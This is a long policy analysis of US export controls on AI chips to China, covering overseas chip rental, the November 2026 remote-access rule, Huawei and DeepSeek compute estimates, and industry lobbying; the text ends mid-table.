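A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can still use them over the internet. An operator in Malaysia, for example, buys the chips legally and installs them in a data centre there. The Chinese company leases time on them, uploads its data and code, and runs the training from China. When training ends, it downloads the model's weights (the numbers the model has learned), so it has the finished model in China even though the chips stayed in Malaysia.

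Renting chips abroad was legal for most Chinese companies until November 2026, because American export law dealt mainly with goods that cross borders. BIS had held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated such leases as indirect violations of the chip ban, but the Trump administration dropped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Companies on the Entity List still needed a licence to rent restricted chips, and it was illegal to hide behind a shell company or smuggle the chips into China, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "Risks are rising for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute").

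Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that two American companies, Google and Microsoft, offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. Renting became more common after the US restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing a Financial Times report, names Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that train models in Southeast Asia.

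People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese developers had compromised by training models abroad and running the finished models at home. This split resembles Beijing's policy on the H200.

### How renting differs from owning

The owner of an imported chip can keep using it after an embargo begins, but a renter loses access as soon as the data centre operator closes the account, and can't build up a stockpile beforehand. The operator also knows who its customers are, how many chips they use and for how long. In theory, rental is therefore much better suited than chip sales to both the panopticon and chokepoint effects that Farrell and Newman describe.

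A company that rents chips keeps the models it has trained on them, even if it later loses access. Suppose a company needs 10,000 rented chips for 90 days to train a model. Losing access on day 60 would force it to finish the training on whatever other chips it could find, while losing access on day 91 would only stop it from training its next model on the rented chips. Washington can therefore slow Chinese companies' work on future models by cutting off their access to rented chips, but it can't take back the models they have already trained.

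ForkLog's *Media*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the Entity List, rented Nvidia A100s on other companies' clusters. Unnamed iFlytek employees said this was expensive, but that long-term use was effectively the same as owning the chips. A tenant with a secure lease of several years may not feel very dependent.

The panopticon effect is also weaker than it looks, because what an operator knows doesn't automatically reach the US government. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that about 84% of data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and may learn little about what its tenants' machines are doing. The two largest China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's top ten, and ByteDance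 is their main link to China. They have little commercial reason to volunteer information about such an important customer.

### The scale of overseas rental

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS didn't give a figure when it announced its November rule. The amount can't be worked out from Nvidia's accounts either. Caijing notes that Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

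The most useful estimate, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress and cited by Garcia Herrero, puts rented compute at 23% of China's total in 2026 and up to 32% in 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute, but this was an illustration rather than a measurement.

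These numbers are easier to compare if we express each as the ratio of rented to owned chips. If rented chips make up a share $r$ of China's total and Chinese companies own the rest, that ratio is $r/(1-r)$.

| Source | Rented share of total | Added to owned compute |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 23% | 30% |
| Institute for Progress, 2027 | Up to 32% | Up to 47% |
| King's illustration, 2026 | More than 37% | More than 60% |

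Even the highest figure, 60%, would leave China far behind the United States. King estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, so adding 60% would bring it to about 8% at most. Pham and Scholten's figures imply a starting ratio of about 20%, so estimates of that ratio vary widely too. But rental probably matters more than these totals suggest, because Chinese companies use it mainly for training, where they find Nvidia chips hardest to replace.

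Garcia Herrero also estimates, from known owners and tenants, that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. Data centres do much besides AI, so neither figure converts directly into a number of AI chips. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity grew rapidly, from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to research that Caijing cites.

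### Remote access becomes a political issue

Congress tried to close the gap before BIS did. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Two Republicans and two Democrats backed a Senate version, but the Senate was still considering the bill in August. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cloud access is the easiest option for companies that can't import chips, and such a law would probably require cloud providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do.

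Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, drew attention to the issue in July. Caijing reports that it came close to the best American models in several tests and beat some of them. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had trained it on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to get around US controls. Those chips are more advanced than the H200. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying abilities from an Anthropic model by training on its answers. If both accusations are true, rented chips explain only part of K3's performance.

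Two weeks later, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington could learn about a particular cluster. But the review began years after American companies started renting chips to Chinese customers, so the United States seems to have made little systematic use of its opportunity to monitor those customers.

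The issue then became a scandal because of Megaspeed International. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* reports that the company used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. In November unnamed US officials alleged that a former Megaspeed executive who had been romantically involved with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the allegations groundless, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

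The business model was already a concern before these allegations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, but that the Commerce Department had obstructed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted to the end.

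### The November 2026 rule

The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. (The text uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because an executive order told agencies to do so.)

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. There is some evidence for this in Malaysia's case. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Exporters that meet reporting requirements don't need a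 licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States.

A separate requirement covers data centres in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will supply a significant amount of compute to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to such a company's subsidiary. The embargoed countries include China, which under US export law includes Hong Kong. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media.

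"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

That limit is small for an AI data centre. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in China would exceed it about 13 times over. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share computing resources over a network.

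BIS controls the chip according to its intended use, so it didn't have to define computing power as an export and can act even though the Senate hasn't passed the House bill. This approach is simplest for chips that Nvidia hasn't yet shipped. Under the rule, a data centre that takes on large Chinese customers after installing its chips must get a licence then. Operators that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

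In guidance on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told legitimate data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop their existing operations. Morrison Foerster says some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are open to challenge. Whatever the courts decide, an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply. Washington has less leverage over an operator that already has all the chips it needs, at least until those chips become outdated.

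BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences for chips or lower their status in the export-control system.

### Does rental slow the race or supply it?

The case for allowing rental is that it gives Chinese developers less reason to switch to Huawei and lets Washington limit or end their access later. The United States could also set conditions on access, such as requiring companies to report their largest training runs. Mayer and colleagues' work on sanctions supports this approach, since a government can threaten to withdraw only what it still provides.

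The case against rental is that it directly increases what Chinese laboratories can do. BIS made this argument in the rule, which it expects to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. BIS listed weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the models' possible uses. Rental also makes limits on chip sales less effective, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they can't buy in China.

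So far the evidence favours the critics on capability. If Kratsios is right about Kimi K3, a Chinese laboratory used rented chips to train a model close to the American frontier. There is little sign that rental reduced China's effort to build its own chips. Beijing appears to have tolerated rental while holding back H200 imports and reserving much of the home market for Chinese chips. Chinese developers could train on the best hardware abroad without taking many sales from Huawei, so rental helped China keep up in AI while it built its own chip industry.

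Ending rental should reduce the compute available for training over the next year or two, but it may not slow the race by every measure, because it gives Chinese companies another reason to invest in domestic chips. The rule also restricts one of the substitutes for rented chips by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made at TSMC and other foreign factories.

A less restrictive policy might have allowed continued access but required systematic reporting. The United States could then have observed Chinese training and kept a credible threat to cut off access, though it would also have supplied more compute. BIS could still do something similar through its case-by-case licences. If it refuses nearly all of them, the United States will give up both the information and the threat.

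### Early responses

Chinese companies began to react before BIS announced the rule. Three people told Reuters that companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared the Huang scandal would lead to tighter controls (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). One large Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving capacity, and smaller laboratories considered approaching providers in Southeast Asia. Like the earlier stockpiling of chips, this is what Copeland's theory predicts a buyer will do if it expects to lose access.

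China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule. When Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, the foreign ministry replied that China's AI progress came partly from technological self-reliance, and objected to politicising trade and technology. Garcia Herrero thinks the rule's future depends on talks before the truce expires on 10 January, and that China could use its hold on rare earths as leverage in them. Existing operators don't need licences until more than a month after that date, so the two governments have time to bargain over how many BIS will grant.

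The host countries have a lot to lose. Singapore was reviewing the rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has links to China. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of this, more than European or Chinese banks. American investors are also exposed, because US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators. American cloud companies may benefit, because they don't need a licence to bring in chips for their own use and could take over the space that Chinese tenants leave.

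It is too early to tell whether the rule has made Chinese companies switch to domestic chips. Before the rule, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips were already running popular models and starting to train new ones. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below that of the H100. Replacing one rented H100 would therefore take between two and four of these chips, even if they worked together as well as H100s do. Huawei and Cambricon must also compete with designers of phone and car chips for capacity at SMIC's factories.

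Beijing could replace much of the lost training capacity sooner by letting in some of the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, but Chinese companies would then rely more on Nvidia chips inside China.

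## Measured effects on Chinese chips, computing power and AI models

Chinese AI companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. Supporters of export controls cite the gap in computing power, and critics cite how close the models are. Neither fact by itself shows what effect the controls had.

### China's share of the world's compute

Researchers add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the speed of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

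Estimates of the US lead over China in AI compute vary. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that gave the United States about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at roughly seven times, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times.

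| Estimate | US compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Tao, November 2025 | About 5 |
| Wang, November 2026 | About 7 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | About 9 |
| King, owned chips only, 2026 | More than 20 |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Epoch AI, for example, counts chips it infers were sold to companies based in China but excludes smuggled chips.

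Smuggled chips could account for a large share of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies that about 1.3 million came from other sources. If that 1.3 million figure is right, smuggled chips made up between 18% and 55% of the total. Even at the top of the range, China would have had less computing power than Google, which holds about 5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count.

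### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres and runs on Huawei's chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates its capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running. Huawei's sales record suggested which chips the buildings contained.

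Horinger had an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The range for Horinger's share is 3% to 12%, if the figure for Colossus 2 is accurate.

Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 14-fold gap amounts to

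$$7 \times \log_2 14 \approx 27 \text{ months}.$$

The largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is also growing more slowly than the record for the largest site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then, the record would have more than quadrupled if it kept growing at its recent pace.

Horinger, China's flagship domestic site, is weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than it seems, because much of its computing power probably depends on foreign-made parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processor dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025.

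### What limits Huawei's output

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full study, on which the article is based, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

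Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI worked out where Huawei could get enough of it for each version of the chip:

| Ascend version | Source of memory | Estimated output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

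Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and about a third rely on foreign supplies. The slower memory in the 950PR is adequate for processing a user's prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic. It is more of a limitation when generating the answer, because the chip must then read the model's weights from memory over and over.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory stacks before the December 2024 US export controls on this memory took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

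Chinese memory production is growing fast, but it won't remove the gap. Epoch AI splits the difference in output into the amount of usable memory each company has and the amount of computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

These figures compare Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, so the gap in 2026 is larger than the 25-fold gap given above. Huawei's memory shortage eases over the two years, but its processors fall further behind, partly because of controls on chipmaking machines. Without EUV lithography, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

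Huawei could compensate with larger processors, but these are harder to make without faults. If a wafer has $D$ evenly spread defects per square centimetre, the share of working dies of area $A$ square centimetres is about $e^{-DA}$. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 45% of dies the size of the 950's (about 400 square millimetres). Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason as it came to depend more on SMIC.

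SMIC's total capacity limits Huawei's output less than memory does. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's Ascend chips would require at most 20,000 in its baseline scenario. A further control on memory would therefore reduce Huawei's output more than an equally strict limit on SMIC's capacity, at least for the next year or two.

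All these figures depend on outside estimates of what Chinese factories produce, so they could be far off. Epoch AI's conclusion is still fairly robust. Even if China expanded memory production 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### DeepSeek on Ascend

Huawei's chips have improved more at running models than at training them. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

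By December 2026, DeepSeek was using Ascend 950 chips to serve substantial live traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median request got its first token (a word or part of one) after 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, but the system had already processed and stored most of that, which shortened the wait. This is good evidence that Ascend can run a commercial model quickly. Whether it does so as cheaply as Nvidia's chips depends on how many chips the traffic needed.

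There is less evidence on training. Quartz (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for some of V4's training, but that their share of the work is unknown. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible, along with leaked remarks about Huawei's hardware by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

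Export controls are a large part of why Huawei and DeepSeek work together. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which DeepSeek gets compute it can't buy elsewhere and Huawei gets a leading laboratory to test and improve its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Nvidia's software improved through the same kind of cooperation with American laboratories, so the controls may help Huawei gain experienced users, which it finds hardest to buy.

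That process is at an early stage. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least a few more years. The code DeepSeek released in December also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company has not committed to using only Chinese chips.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would have roughly the compute that Horinger has now. It would also need half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

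### How far behind Chinese models are

Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, said the lead was several months or more. A few months later, the Center for European Policy Analysis described Chinese and American models as nearing parity. Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI*, says the lead has grown from three to six months to nine months. The November rule on overseas data centres can't have caused that increase, since it had been in force for only ten days when Parekh wrote.

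Test scores suggest a smaller gap. *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding the best US and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. But score gaps shrink on any test that both countries' models have nearly mastered, so they are hard to convert into a lead measured in months.

The lag in models is much shorter than the 27-month lag in the size of data centres. Part of the explanation is that extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. These numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

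$$\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9.$$

On that assumption, halving a laboratory's compute would slow its research by about 30%.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. If Chinese laboratories worked 1.9 times more slowly and got nothing from their rivals, they would accomplish in a year what American laboratories do in a little over six months, and so fall nearly six months further behind each year. Their lag has not grown nearly that fast since 2023. They must be making up the difference in other ways, such as renting chips abroad, reading published research or copying American models.

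One way of copying is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, which has an interest because it competes with Chinese laboratories, wants the US government to disrupt distillation as well as tighten controls on compute. Other American technology companies have defended distillation as a technique that every major laboratory uses. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, so a small gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

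RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A laboratory short of chips can still get enough to train one excellent model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and serving customers. Parrack estimates that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. That difference may matter more for military or economic power than a lead of a few months.

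### Chinese effort before and after the controls

China's main data-centre programme, like its plans to make its own chips, began before the country-wide controls. In early 2022 Beijing launched "East Data, West Compute" to build data centres in western regions. The target was a national capacity of 300 exaFLOPS (300 billion billion calculations a second) by 2025, according to Hanso (2025). A year into the programme, China had 633 large data centres.

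The plans have since become much bigger. According to Hart, the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. The old and new targets probably refer to different kinds of arithmetic, so dividing one by the other would exaggerate the growth. If the new target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

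Some of this construction has little to do with fear of the United States. Tao reports that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, encouraged by subsidies and by a central policy of building somewhat ahead of demand. A mayor who wants investment would have good reason to build one regardless of US policy.

Private spending totals also don't show that Chinese companies were responding to the controls. Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 65% in 2025, with $70 billion of investment, according to DC Journal. But AI spending also rose sharply in the United States, where no foreign government had cut off the supply of chips. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion over three years.

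High-bandwidth memory offers a better test, because the United States restricted it on a known date. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. High-bandwidth memory takes up 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026 and could take up more than 30% by 2030. CXMT is shifting production towards memory that China can no longer import, which suggests that the control increased CXMT's effort. Demand for AI chips could also explain the shift, since memory makers everywhere are making it. However, Huawei had hardly any other legal source, so the control almost certainly made it a more dependable customer for CXMT.

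Beijing's refusal of most H200s in 2026 is the clearest change in behaviour, because commercial demand can't explain it. The refusal came years after the first US controls and just after Washington had loosened them, so it seems to be a reaction to US export policy over those years rather than to any single rule.

Studies of individual firms can separate causes better than national totals can. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. It found that these suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers in general, including some that the controls didn't cover. The suppliers showed no sign of replacing those customers with others in the United States or friendly countries. They lost a combined $130 billion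 in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell.

These results show that controls can cut trade by more than the law requires and can weaken the seller's industry too. They are a poor guide to Nvidia, whose sales outside China have since grown enormously. They also can't show whether Chinese companies tried harder as a result. Comparing Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms wouldn't settle that question. The country-wide rules restrict the unlisted firms too, and Beijing tends to direct subsidies and orders to the listed ones, so a difference between the groups would mix the effect of losing American suppliers with the effect of gaining Chinese support.

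### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* says Chinese companies focused on cheaper, more efficient AI because they knew that matching American compute would take time.

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known example. In its December 2024 technical report, the company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and that the final run cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. To make up for the H800's slower data exchange, DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage data transfers and arranged the work so that calculation could continue during the transfers. They would have had less reason to do this on unrestricted chips, so the controls probably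 prompted a new technique in this case.

The connection is weaker for other techniques. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the code for Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. It also used a compact 16-bit number format and software that divides a model among many chips. But Google developed the number format and Microsoft developed the software, so Tencent was applying American methods. Gupta and colleagues point out that American universities, which can't afford many chips either, use similar methods.

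They conclude that better software overcomes limits on hardware. Their case supports a narrower claim, that the 2023 export thresholds left China with a useful training chip. Tencent used the H20, a legal Nvidia chip with more memory than the usual H100, so the case doesn't show that it could have managed without Nvidia.

Low prices are also ambiguous evidence of efficiency. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. A company may charge little because its model is cheap to run, or because it accepts a smaller profit to win customers. DeepSeek expected to cut the price later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950s, which suggests chip supply was keeping the price up.

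Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

The main reply to the efficiency argument is that better methods also help the side with more chips. Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. A Chinese method that doubles what each chip can do gives China the equivalent of 20 units, which cuts the American advantage from 9 times to 4.5 times. When American laboratories adopt the method, they have the equivalent of 180 units, and the advantage returns to 9 times. DeepSeek publishes its models and much of its code, so American laboratories can adopt its methods quickly.

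The reply is right about the relative gap, with one exception. A technique that makes up for slow connections between chips helps a laboratory less if its chips already have fast ones, so DeepSeek's work on the H800 may have helped China more than it helped the United States.

But some risks depend on what China can do, however far ahead the United States is. If training a model that could help design a biological weapon takes 15 units of compute, China can't train one with 10 units but can with the equivalent of 20. For these risks, greater efficiency shortens the delay that controls can cause, even if it leaves the gap between the two countries unchanged.

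### How China would have fared with open trade

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls should be judged by the gap in compute between the United States and China, not by whether China learns to make its own chips. The gap is a reasonable test of capability, but export controls are only one of its causes. Chan attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories partly to export controls and partly to a lack of money. The United States would have more compute than China even under open trade.

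Forecasts suggest that chip exports would greatly increase China's computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that a complete ban on exporting American AI chips to China in 2026, with no smuggling, would let the United States acquire 31 times as much compute as China that year. Allowing exports of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would cut that ratio to less than 4. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

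Such forecasts need adjusting for the Huawei chips that Chinese companies would no longer buy. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100. If three million of them had replaced every chip that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, China would still have gained

$$3.0 - 0.88 \approx 2.1 \text{ million H100-equivalents}.$$

Open trade would therefore have raised China's capability this year even if it had eliminated Huawei's sales. In terms of the earlier example, the controls have raised the cost of compute by more than China has raised its spending in response.

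China would probably also have more computing power with trade than without it for the rest of the decade. China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue before the controls tightened. If it bought a fifth of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, it would get almost 20 million, more than Huawei would make in 2030 under the most optimistic assumptions. The advantage of trade would disappear if Huawei fell behind for lack of customers and Washington then cut China off.

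It is less clear how open trade would have changed China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The Institute for Progress argued in a second analysis that selling China more chips would do little to slow it. Beijing's refusal of most H200s supports this, but only as a claim about China after years of export controls. Without the controls, Beijing might have let Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, as they did before 2022, and subsidised Huawei less urgently.

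No other country can show how China would have developed without the US controls. The best available comparisons are within China, between products that the United States restricted and similar ones that it didn't, measured before and after each rule. Smuggling weakens these comparisons because restricted products were still partly available. With a third of China's compute possibly smuggled, the controls as enforced had a much smaller effect than a complete ban would have had.

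Stockpiles make it hard to tell when the memory controls take effect. Chinese firms imported extra memory before the December 2024 rule and used it in 2025, when Huawei's output held up. Comparing the two years would therefore make the controls seem to have had little effect. If Epoch AI is right that the stockpile runs out in 2026, Huawei's production in 2027 will be the first good test of the controls.

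## How chip and AI firms lobbied, and what they won

The commercial peace theory predicts that companies that profit from trade will urge their governments to show restraint. American chip companies have lobbied hard to keep selling to China, but they have rarely asked either government to compete less in AI. Nvidia's main argument for selling chips to China is that the sales will help the United States win the AI race.

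### Huawei and the AI Diffusion Rule

Huawei bought about $11 billion of goods from American suppliers in 2018, the year before the US government put it on the Entity List. Within weeks of the listing, Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx quietly asked the Commerce Department to ease the ban on sales to Huawei. They argued that chips for phones and ordinary servers posed less risk than 5G equipment. After meeting Xi Jinping in Osaka that June, President Trump said American companies could sell Huawei goods that raised no serious security problem.

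The suppliers won exceptions but didn't change the policy. Qualcomm warned that foreign competitors would take a market worth up to $8 billion, and in 2020 it got a licence to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei. The same year, Washington extended its Huawei ban to foreign factories that used American tools.

Nvidia wanted the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn. In January 2025 it called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American leadership without improving security. Microsoft, which was building data centres in countries subject to the rule's caps, asked the Trump administration to loosen it. Anthropic wanted the rule tightened, and cited smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake baby bump and among live lobsters, accounts that Nvidia called "tall tales".

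When the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, it gave much the same reasons as the industry, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. But Trump also had his own reasons, since he was in the Gulf that week to announce large AI deals that the rule would have complicated.

### What the spending records show

American companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The quarterly figures below come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

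| Company | April–June 2025 | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
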